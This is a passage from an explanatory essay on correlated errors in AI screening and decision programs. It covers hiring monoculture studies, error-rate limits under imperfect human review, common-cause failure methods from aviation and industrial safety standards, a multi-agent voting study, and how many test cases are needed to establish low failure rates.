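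*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency in systems that companies had already deployed. Improvements to the models mostly did not reduce it, and cases that were ambiguous to people accounted for only part of it.

### Twenty firms and the same CVs

Kim and colleagues also used their 20 models' ratings of CVs to simulate a job market in which firms screen applicants with language models. The ratings covered 60 CVs and 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, every firm hired for the same kind of job and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest.

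If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none. Using a variety of models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than a single model would have, but far more than random rankings would have.

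Some of the 20% may be people whose CVs really were weak for the job, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so the figure is not an error rate. Twenty perfect recruiters would all pick the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview even though nobody had made a mistake. The 0.3% is the share who would get no interview if firms ignored the CVs altogether.

Human ratings can help separate deserved rejections from shared errors. Suppose no firm interviews either of two applicants. People and models all rate the first 2 out of 10 because the CV is weak. People rate the second 9, but the models give her 4 or 5. Subtracting the human rating from each model's rating leaves zero for the first applicant and −5 or −4 for the second, so only the shared error remains.

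Kim and colleagues used this subtraction to get their correlation of about 0.65 between models. But they calculated the 20% without the human ratings, so we don't know how many of those applicants deserved an interview. To find out, someone could take the quarter of applicants whom people rated highest and count how many got no interview. Even that count would depend on the raters, who may share a bias with the models.

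### Real job applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, uses real hiring records from pymetrics, a company whose programs screened 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks, and a program used the results to decide whether to recommend each applicant for the position. The programs did not recommend about 42% of applications, and the researchers count these as rejections because employers rarely considered them further.

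Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Rejection from all positions was more common than chance would predict for every number of applications the researchers examined.

Occasionally the cause was that two employers used the same program. More often, different programs scored the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. If someone played badly because she was ill that day, those results could affect every application she made through pymetrics for most of a year.

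The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 programs, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But in a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the programs' decisions had been independent.

The study can't show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because it has no separate measure of the applicants' ability. Some applicants may have been weak candidates whom good recruiters would also have rejected repeatedly. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance predicts, which the researchers take as a sign that the excess at pymetrics is distinctive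 to algorithmic hiring.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to keep rejecting the same ones. Real applicants differ much more, so their rejections would probably cluster even if every employer used its own recruiters.

### The same number of jobs

If the number of jobs is fixed, an applicant whom every firm wrongly rejects leaves a place for somebody else. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, use this to argue that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. (Both also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.)

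They also argue that applicants can benefit on average. When every firm ranks candidates the same way, someone who gets one offer tends to get several and can take the job she likes best. When firms rank differently, her only offer may come from her tenth choice. A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who have time to send out many applications.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. People who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. But sending 30 applications instead of one made someone only about twice as likely to find work under a shared model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. Among the arrangements that used language models, the single shared model also gave the applicants whom people had rated highest the worst chance of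 a job. The gains went to applicants the model favoured, including some it overrated.

The argument also depends on a fixed number of places, which many institutions don't have. If every insurer uses the same incorrect flood map, a homeowner on a safe street may be unable to get cover anywhere, and her loss doesn't give anyone else a policy. The same is true when a government wrongly refuses someone a benefit that everyone who qualifies is entitled to. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept that if firms took everyone above a fixed score, a person would be more likely to succeed when firms used different algorithms. They set this case aside for hiring because it would mean that using different algorithms creates more jobs.

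### When is exclusion wrong?

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who rejects an applicant because he dislikes the font on her CV makes an arbitrary decision, but does not necessarily wrong her if the decision is isolated. In their view, it becomes a moral problem when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same arbitrary judgement can then shut her out of a wide range of opportunities.

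On this account, the error rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a program is acceptable. A program that misjudges 1% of applicants might be tolerable at one firm but not if it controls entry to a whole industry. Rejection everywhere can be justified, though. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) gave the example of someone who applies to work as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture shuts out more people than a mix of different algorithms would. If employers share one algorithm, the person it ranks second will miss the first job but get the next one, whereas someone ranked second by 90 different algorithms could miss 90 jobs if each algorithm ranks a different person first. They also expect any decent algorithm to take new experience and qualifications into account, so the same people shouldn't lose out year after year.

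Their first point is right for a market where firms hire one after another from a full ranking. Their second is too optimistic about some real systems. They say a program that ignores everything applicants can change is a caricature, but for 330 days at a time, pymetrics gave applicants no chance to improve their game results.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared system can fail to discover its mistakes. If the first few recruiters on a hiring website scroll past a candidate, the site may stop showing her to others and never collect evidence that she was good. If firms use separate systems, one of them may still hire her, and her success then gives the others evidence that they were wrong. In their simulations of repeated choices between two options, people who shared all their information failed to identify the better option more often than people who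 learned in separate groups.

One possible remedy is to average several algorithms into a single shared one. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, this picked better candidates than either separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. But every firm using the averaged algorithm would still underrate the same applicants. Hedden and Raghavan also describe later work in which Creel instead recommends that each firm make some screening decisions at random. A firm that interviews a few randomly chosen applicants its program rejected gives them a second chance and learns how often the program is wrong.

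## How low must the error rate be when errors are hidden or shared?

Suppose the insurer wants its claims program to do no more harm than its human assessors. The same error rate would be enough if both made equally serious errors, reviewers caught the program's errors as often as the assessors', and nobody relied on one copy of the program to back up another. When these conditions fail, the program usually needs a lower error rate, and simple arithmetic can roughly estimate how much lower.

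### Hidden errors

The undetected error rate is the share of cases that are wrong and stay wrong after review. If a worker has error rate $e$ and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the errors, it is $e(1-c)$. With H for human and A for AI, the AI leaves no more undetected errors than the person if

$$e_A \le e_H \times \frac{1-c_H}{1-c_A}$$

Suppose the assessors get 1% of claims wrong, and the supervisor catches 90% of their errors but only 40% of the program's. In 10,000 claims the assessors make 100 errors, and she misses ten. If the program had the same error rate, she would miss 60. The formula gives a limit of 1% × 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17%, which is a sixth of the assessors' rate. At that rate the program makes about 17 errors, and she catches seven and misses ten.

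The table keeps the human error rate at 1% and varies the catch rates:

| Human errors caught | AI errors caught | Highest acceptable AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1% |
| 90% | 70% | 0.33% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.17% |
| 95% | 40% | 0.08% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.67% |
| 90% | 95% | 2% |

A small change in a high catch rate has a large effect on the limit. If the supervisor catches 95% of the assessors' errors instead of 90%, the limit halves. By contrast, the limit drops only from 0.17% to 0.14% if she catches 30% of the program's errors instead of 40%. In this example, the insurer should therefore measure most carefully how often she misses human errors.

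Both catch rates here are invented. A low catch rate for AI errors is plausible, since readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted about 65% of one model's wrong answers. But studies of people reviewing AI output have rarely measured how well the same reviewers catch human errors.

The supervisor may also catch a smaller share of the program's errors as the program improves, because people tend to miss more when errors are rare. There is a limit to how much this can matter. Even if she caught none of the program's errors, an error rate of 0.1% would be low enough, because that is the assessors' undetected error rate. An insurer that doesn't trust its estimate of the AI catch rate can simply require the program to be as accurate before review as the assessors are after it. (This assumes that she doesn't add errors by overturning correct decisions.)

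Some AI errors are easier to catch than human ones. Suppose a trainee lawyer misreads 1% of the cases she cites, and a colleague catches 80% of those mistakes. Suppose also that a language model invents 10% of the cases it cites, and a program that looks up every citation catches 98% of the inventions. Either way, 0.2% of the original citations would remain wrong in the finished brief. But the model would create much more work, because for every 1,000 citations someone would have to replace 98 invented cases, compared with correcting eight misread ones.

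The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If an undetected AI error does $s_A$ of harm on average and an undetected human error does $s_H$, the correct limit is the formula's result times $s_H/s_A$. If undetected AI errors do three times as much harm as human ones, the limit falls from 0.17% to about 0.06%.

These averages should cover only the errors that review misses. For example, suppose 90 of the program's 100 errors are underpayments that each cost a customer £100, and ten are wrongly refused claims that each cost £5,000. The supervisor catches 39 of the underpayments but only one of the refusals, so her catch rate is still 40%. The 60 undetected errors cost customers about £50,000, because nine of them are refusals. Multiplying 60 by £590, the average cost of all 100 errors, would give only about £35,000.

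### Hidden failures in aircraft

Aviation regulators also set stricter limits for more serious failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator on the systems of large aircraft, gives these approximate limits:

| Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
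| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

The guidance has separate advice on latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen, such as a backup pump breaking while the main pump is working. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate serious latent failures as far as is practical, preferably with automatic monitoring. Where they can't, one accepted method is to multiply the part's failure rate by the time a failure could stay hidden and keep the result to 1 in 1,000 or less. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours. If one further failure would cause a catastrophe, that failure must have a probability of no more than about one in a million per hour, which keeps the combined probability to about one in a billion per hour.

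Unlike the formula for undetected errors, this method doesn't use a human catch rate. The FAA says estimating the probability of mistakes by flight or maintenance crews isn't currently feasible. Instead, the manufacturer has to check that the crew will get a warning, recognize it and have time to act. If the crew can't be expected to act successfully, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. By that standard, an insurer whose supervisor misses 60% of the program's errors should redesign the review and also ask for a more accurate program.

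### Shared errors

Another way to reduce harm is to use two channels, meaning two systems that do the same job, so that one can still be right when the other fails. Suppose each of two programs fails on 1% of claims, and the insurer pays a claim wrongly only if both fail. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01% of claims.

To allow for shared failures, engineers use the common-cause fraction, or beta factor, written $\beta$. This is the share of a unit's failures that strike all its counterparts too. Two channels that each have failure rate $e$ then fail together with a probability of roughly

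$$\beta e + [(1-\beta)e]^2$$

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. (Anchan and Sen's common-shock model gives almost the same result with $r$ in place of $\beta$.) If $e$ is 1% and $\beta$ is 10%, the terms are 0.1% and 0.008%, so both channels fail on about 0.11% of claims.

To find out how good each channel must be to get back to 0.01%, set the formula equal to 0.01% and solve for $e$:

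| Common-cause fraction | Both fail, if each fails on 1% | Failure rate each needs for a joint rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 0.40% | 0.025% |

With a common-cause fraction of 10%, each channel has to be about ten times better. Halving each channel's failure rate cuts joint failures to a quarter if the channels are independent, but only to about half once shared causes dominate. Halving the common-cause fraction then reduces them nearly as much, and may be cheaper if it means, say, giving the two programs separate sources of data.

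The fraction of failures that AI systems share is unknown. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39. If that figure applied to the two claims programs, each would need to be about 40 times better. But each of Kohli's judges was wrong on more than a quarter of the items, and programs that rarely fail might share a larger or smaller fraction of their failures.

### Common causes in industrial safety

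IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve before a pipe bursts. It has four levels of reliability for systems that act only when needed. The lowest level allows a system to fail up to one in ten times, while the highest requires fewer than one failure in 10,000.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) applies the IEC 61508 formulas to a safety system with two valves, either of which can stop the flow. If 10% of each valve's failures come from causes that disable both, and the valves are tested once a year, both fail about once in every 950 times they are needed. Recalculating with the association's failure rates shows that shared causes account for about 90% of these double failures. If the valves failed independently, both would fail about once in every 8,000 times.

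In the initial calculation, the whole system makes an accident 777 times less likely. The electronics act when two of the three sensors agree, and for this arrangement the standard requires a common-cause fraction 1.5 times as large, which lowers the figure to 717. Both figures assume that the yearly test finds every hidden failure. When the 61508 Association assumes that the test finds 85% of hidden failures in the valves, 90% in the sensors and 98% in the electronics, the figure falls to 295. The failures it misses stay hidden until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition. In this example, a slightly imperfect test lowers the figure much more than the correction for three sensors does.

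The standard includes tables for estimating the fraction (IEC 2000, Annex D). Engineers answer questions on topics such as the system's design and how people operate it, then add up scores for the answers.

Experience suggests the estimates have been too low in at least one industry. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They suggest assuming that 11% to 20% of failures are shared, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. For shutdown valves, the figure rose from 5% to 12%. Two channels that each fail 1% of the time would fail together more than twice as often at 12% as at 5%. The number of shared failures also varied a lot between installations, so even a good average could be wrong for a particular site.

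### Aviation's rule for the worst failures

The method in IEC 61508 lets a designer make up for shared failures with better components. The FAA doesn't allow this for catastrophes. Under its guidance, no single failure may cause one, however unlikely the failure is, apart from a few cases so implausible that no expert would expect them. The FAA also counts any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. The manufacturer therefore has to look for anything that could disable a system and its backup together. The guidance's examples include fire, loss of power, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

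By the same reasoning, two copies of one language model would count as a single component. Two models from different developers probably would too, since studies have repeatedly found that such models share errors. If a wrong answer could kill people, the system would need a safeguard other than a second model, such as a mechanical limit on the dose a pump can deliver.

This is only an analogy, because the FAA wrote the guidance for aircraft, and even manufacturers may comply with the law in other ways. The rule would also be too strict for most claims, where the insurer can correct a mistake by paying the customer later.

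### When shared errors don't change the expected harm

A program doesn't need a lower error rate just because all its copies make the same mistakes. If the insurer pays £500 for every wrong decision, as in the earlier example, the expected cost of $N$ decisions is $500Ne$ however correlated the errors are, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the events depend on each other.

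Correlation between errors changes the expected harm when people rely on one channel to cover for another, when the insurer can correct only a limited number of errors a day, or when harm grows faster than the number of errors.

For example, suppose harm is proportional to the square of the number of errors in a day, so twice as many errors do four times the harm. The average square equals the mean squared plus the variance. For independent errors averaging ten a day, the mean squared is 100 and the variance is 10, so the average square is 110. In the earlier example of a hard frost, the program makes no errors on 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth, which also averages ten a day. But the average square is 1,000²/100 = 10,000, so the expected harm is about 91 times as great.

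The insurer could bring this harm back to 110 by making such days 91 times rarer, or about one in 25 years. It could get the same result by limiting each bad day to about 105 errors, since 105²/100 is about 110. Cutting the largest possible group of errors to about a tenth therefore reduces the harm as much as cutting the average error rate to a ninety-first. The insurer could limit the size of the group by sending most burst-pipe claims to people or to a program that doesn't share the fault.

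Correlation between failures sometimes reduces harm. Suppose a railway line has ten signals, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and any failure closes the line. The line closes on 9.6% of days if the signals fail independently, but on only 1% if they always fail together.

### Three models and a voting rule

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, used the beta factor to estimate the reliability of a group of AI agents. Three models each read a saved web page from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for a substance, such as methanol or nicotine. The system kept every code that a majority reported. The researchers ran each model ten times on nine substances and excluded three runs because of server errors.

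| | Wrong answers | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 34% to 38% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of the substances have more than one hazard code. Their ranges come from different starting assumptions and leave out sampling error, so the real uncertainty is greater.

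The vote corrected 36 of the 37 wrong answers, but it was not clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers therefore advise teams to compare a group of models with its best member rather than its average member.

The voting rule can itself fail. If it fails with probability $v$, and at least two of the three models fail with probability $m$, the system fails with probability $v + (1-v)m$, so adding more models can't bring the failure rate below $v$. The one wrong vote happened when a server error left only two models. The system then kept a code only if both models reported it, and one of them left a code out. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the rule failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

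The common-cause fraction had little effect in their calculation. With a voting rule that fails once in 1,000 times, raising the fraction from zero to 100% raised the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. But they defined the fraction as a share of the best model's failures, and the best model rarely failed. The fraction therefore leaves out any extra failures that Gemini and Qwen share, even though those two can outvote GPT-5-mini. On substances with several codes, Gemini failed 10% of the time and Qwen 43%. If they failed independently, both would be wrong about 4% of the time, but if Qwen also failed whenever Gemini did, both would be wrong 10% of the time. In the actual runs they never failed on the same substance, but with so few substances, that would happen by chance more than half the time.

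An error can also enter before the vote, for example if all three models read the wrong web page. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between AI agents, over 29,000 runs. About 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal. With faulty messages, groups with a flat structure still succeeded at 53% of tasks, because evidence could reach its destination by another route. Groups arranged in a chain or a hierarchy succeeded at only about 3%.

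### How many tests it takes

The insurer also has to show that its program meets the limit. If the true error rate is $p$, a test of $n$ independent cases shows no errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the test must be long enough that a program with error rate $p$ would pass only 5% of the time. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

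To support the limit of 0.17% (more exactly, one in 600), the program therefore has to get about 1,800 cases right in a row:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.17% | 1,800 | 2,850 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 |

The insurer must set the number of cases beforehand, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the confidence level no longer holds. Even a program with half the permitted error rate would fail the test 78% of the time, by making at least one error in 1,800 cases.

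To show that two channels fail together on no more than 0.01% of cases, the insurer needs about 30,000 cases without a joint failure. It can't instead test each channel on 300 cases and multiply 1% by 1%, because that assumes the channels fail independently.

The test also provides less evidence if the cases resemble each other. Suppose the 1,800 cases come in 180 groups of ten similar claims, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for effective votes gives 1,800/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 327 independent cases. That is enough to rule out an error rate of about 0.9%, but not 0.17%. The insurer would need about 9,900 cases grouped this way to support its original claim.

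In Tunctürk and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs. If the runs were independent, this would support an error rate below about 3.3%. But the runs covered only nine substances, and nine independent cases without an error support only a rate below about 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and when they treated each substance as a single unit, they could no longer show a difference between the vote and the best model.

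### The limits of testing

Testing becomes impractical when the required failure rate is extremely low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

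$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If the only evidence about a system is that it has run without failure so far, there is an even chance that it will last as long again. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. The same formula works for claims. After 1,800 correct decisions, and with no other evidence, the insurer should expect only about a 15% chance that the next 10,000 will all be correct.

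Other evidence can help, but it is rarely strong enough. If all ten projects using a development method have produced a sufficiently reliable program, one calculation still puts the chance that the next project will fail to do so at one in 12.

Finding and fixing faults also brings smaller and smaller gains. In test records that Littlewood and Strigini examined for a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so those that remain are mostly rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures would give good evidence that it hasn't.

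The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so it allows manufacturers to use development assurance. This means checking the requirements, design and implementation systematically, with stricter checks where a failure would be more serious. Littlewood and Strigini had criticized an earlier version of this approach for software because following good practice doesn't show that a program has reached a particular failure rate.

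Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They write that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that this left doubt about whether each result was being judged correctly. AI tests have the same problem. If the insurer's answer key is wrong on 1% of claims, even a perfect program will appear to make 18 errors in 1,800 cases. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they had set a fixed limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

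The other option is to design the wider system so that the program doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines, which never let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Ordinary testing can show whether the insurer's program meets a target of 0.17%, although this means carefully checking a few thousand varied claims for each version. Showing that it meets a target of one in a million would take three million correct decisions in a row. If a wrong refusal could do enough harm to require that target, it would be more practical to have a person decide those claims from the original documents, or to pay customers provisionally while they appeal.
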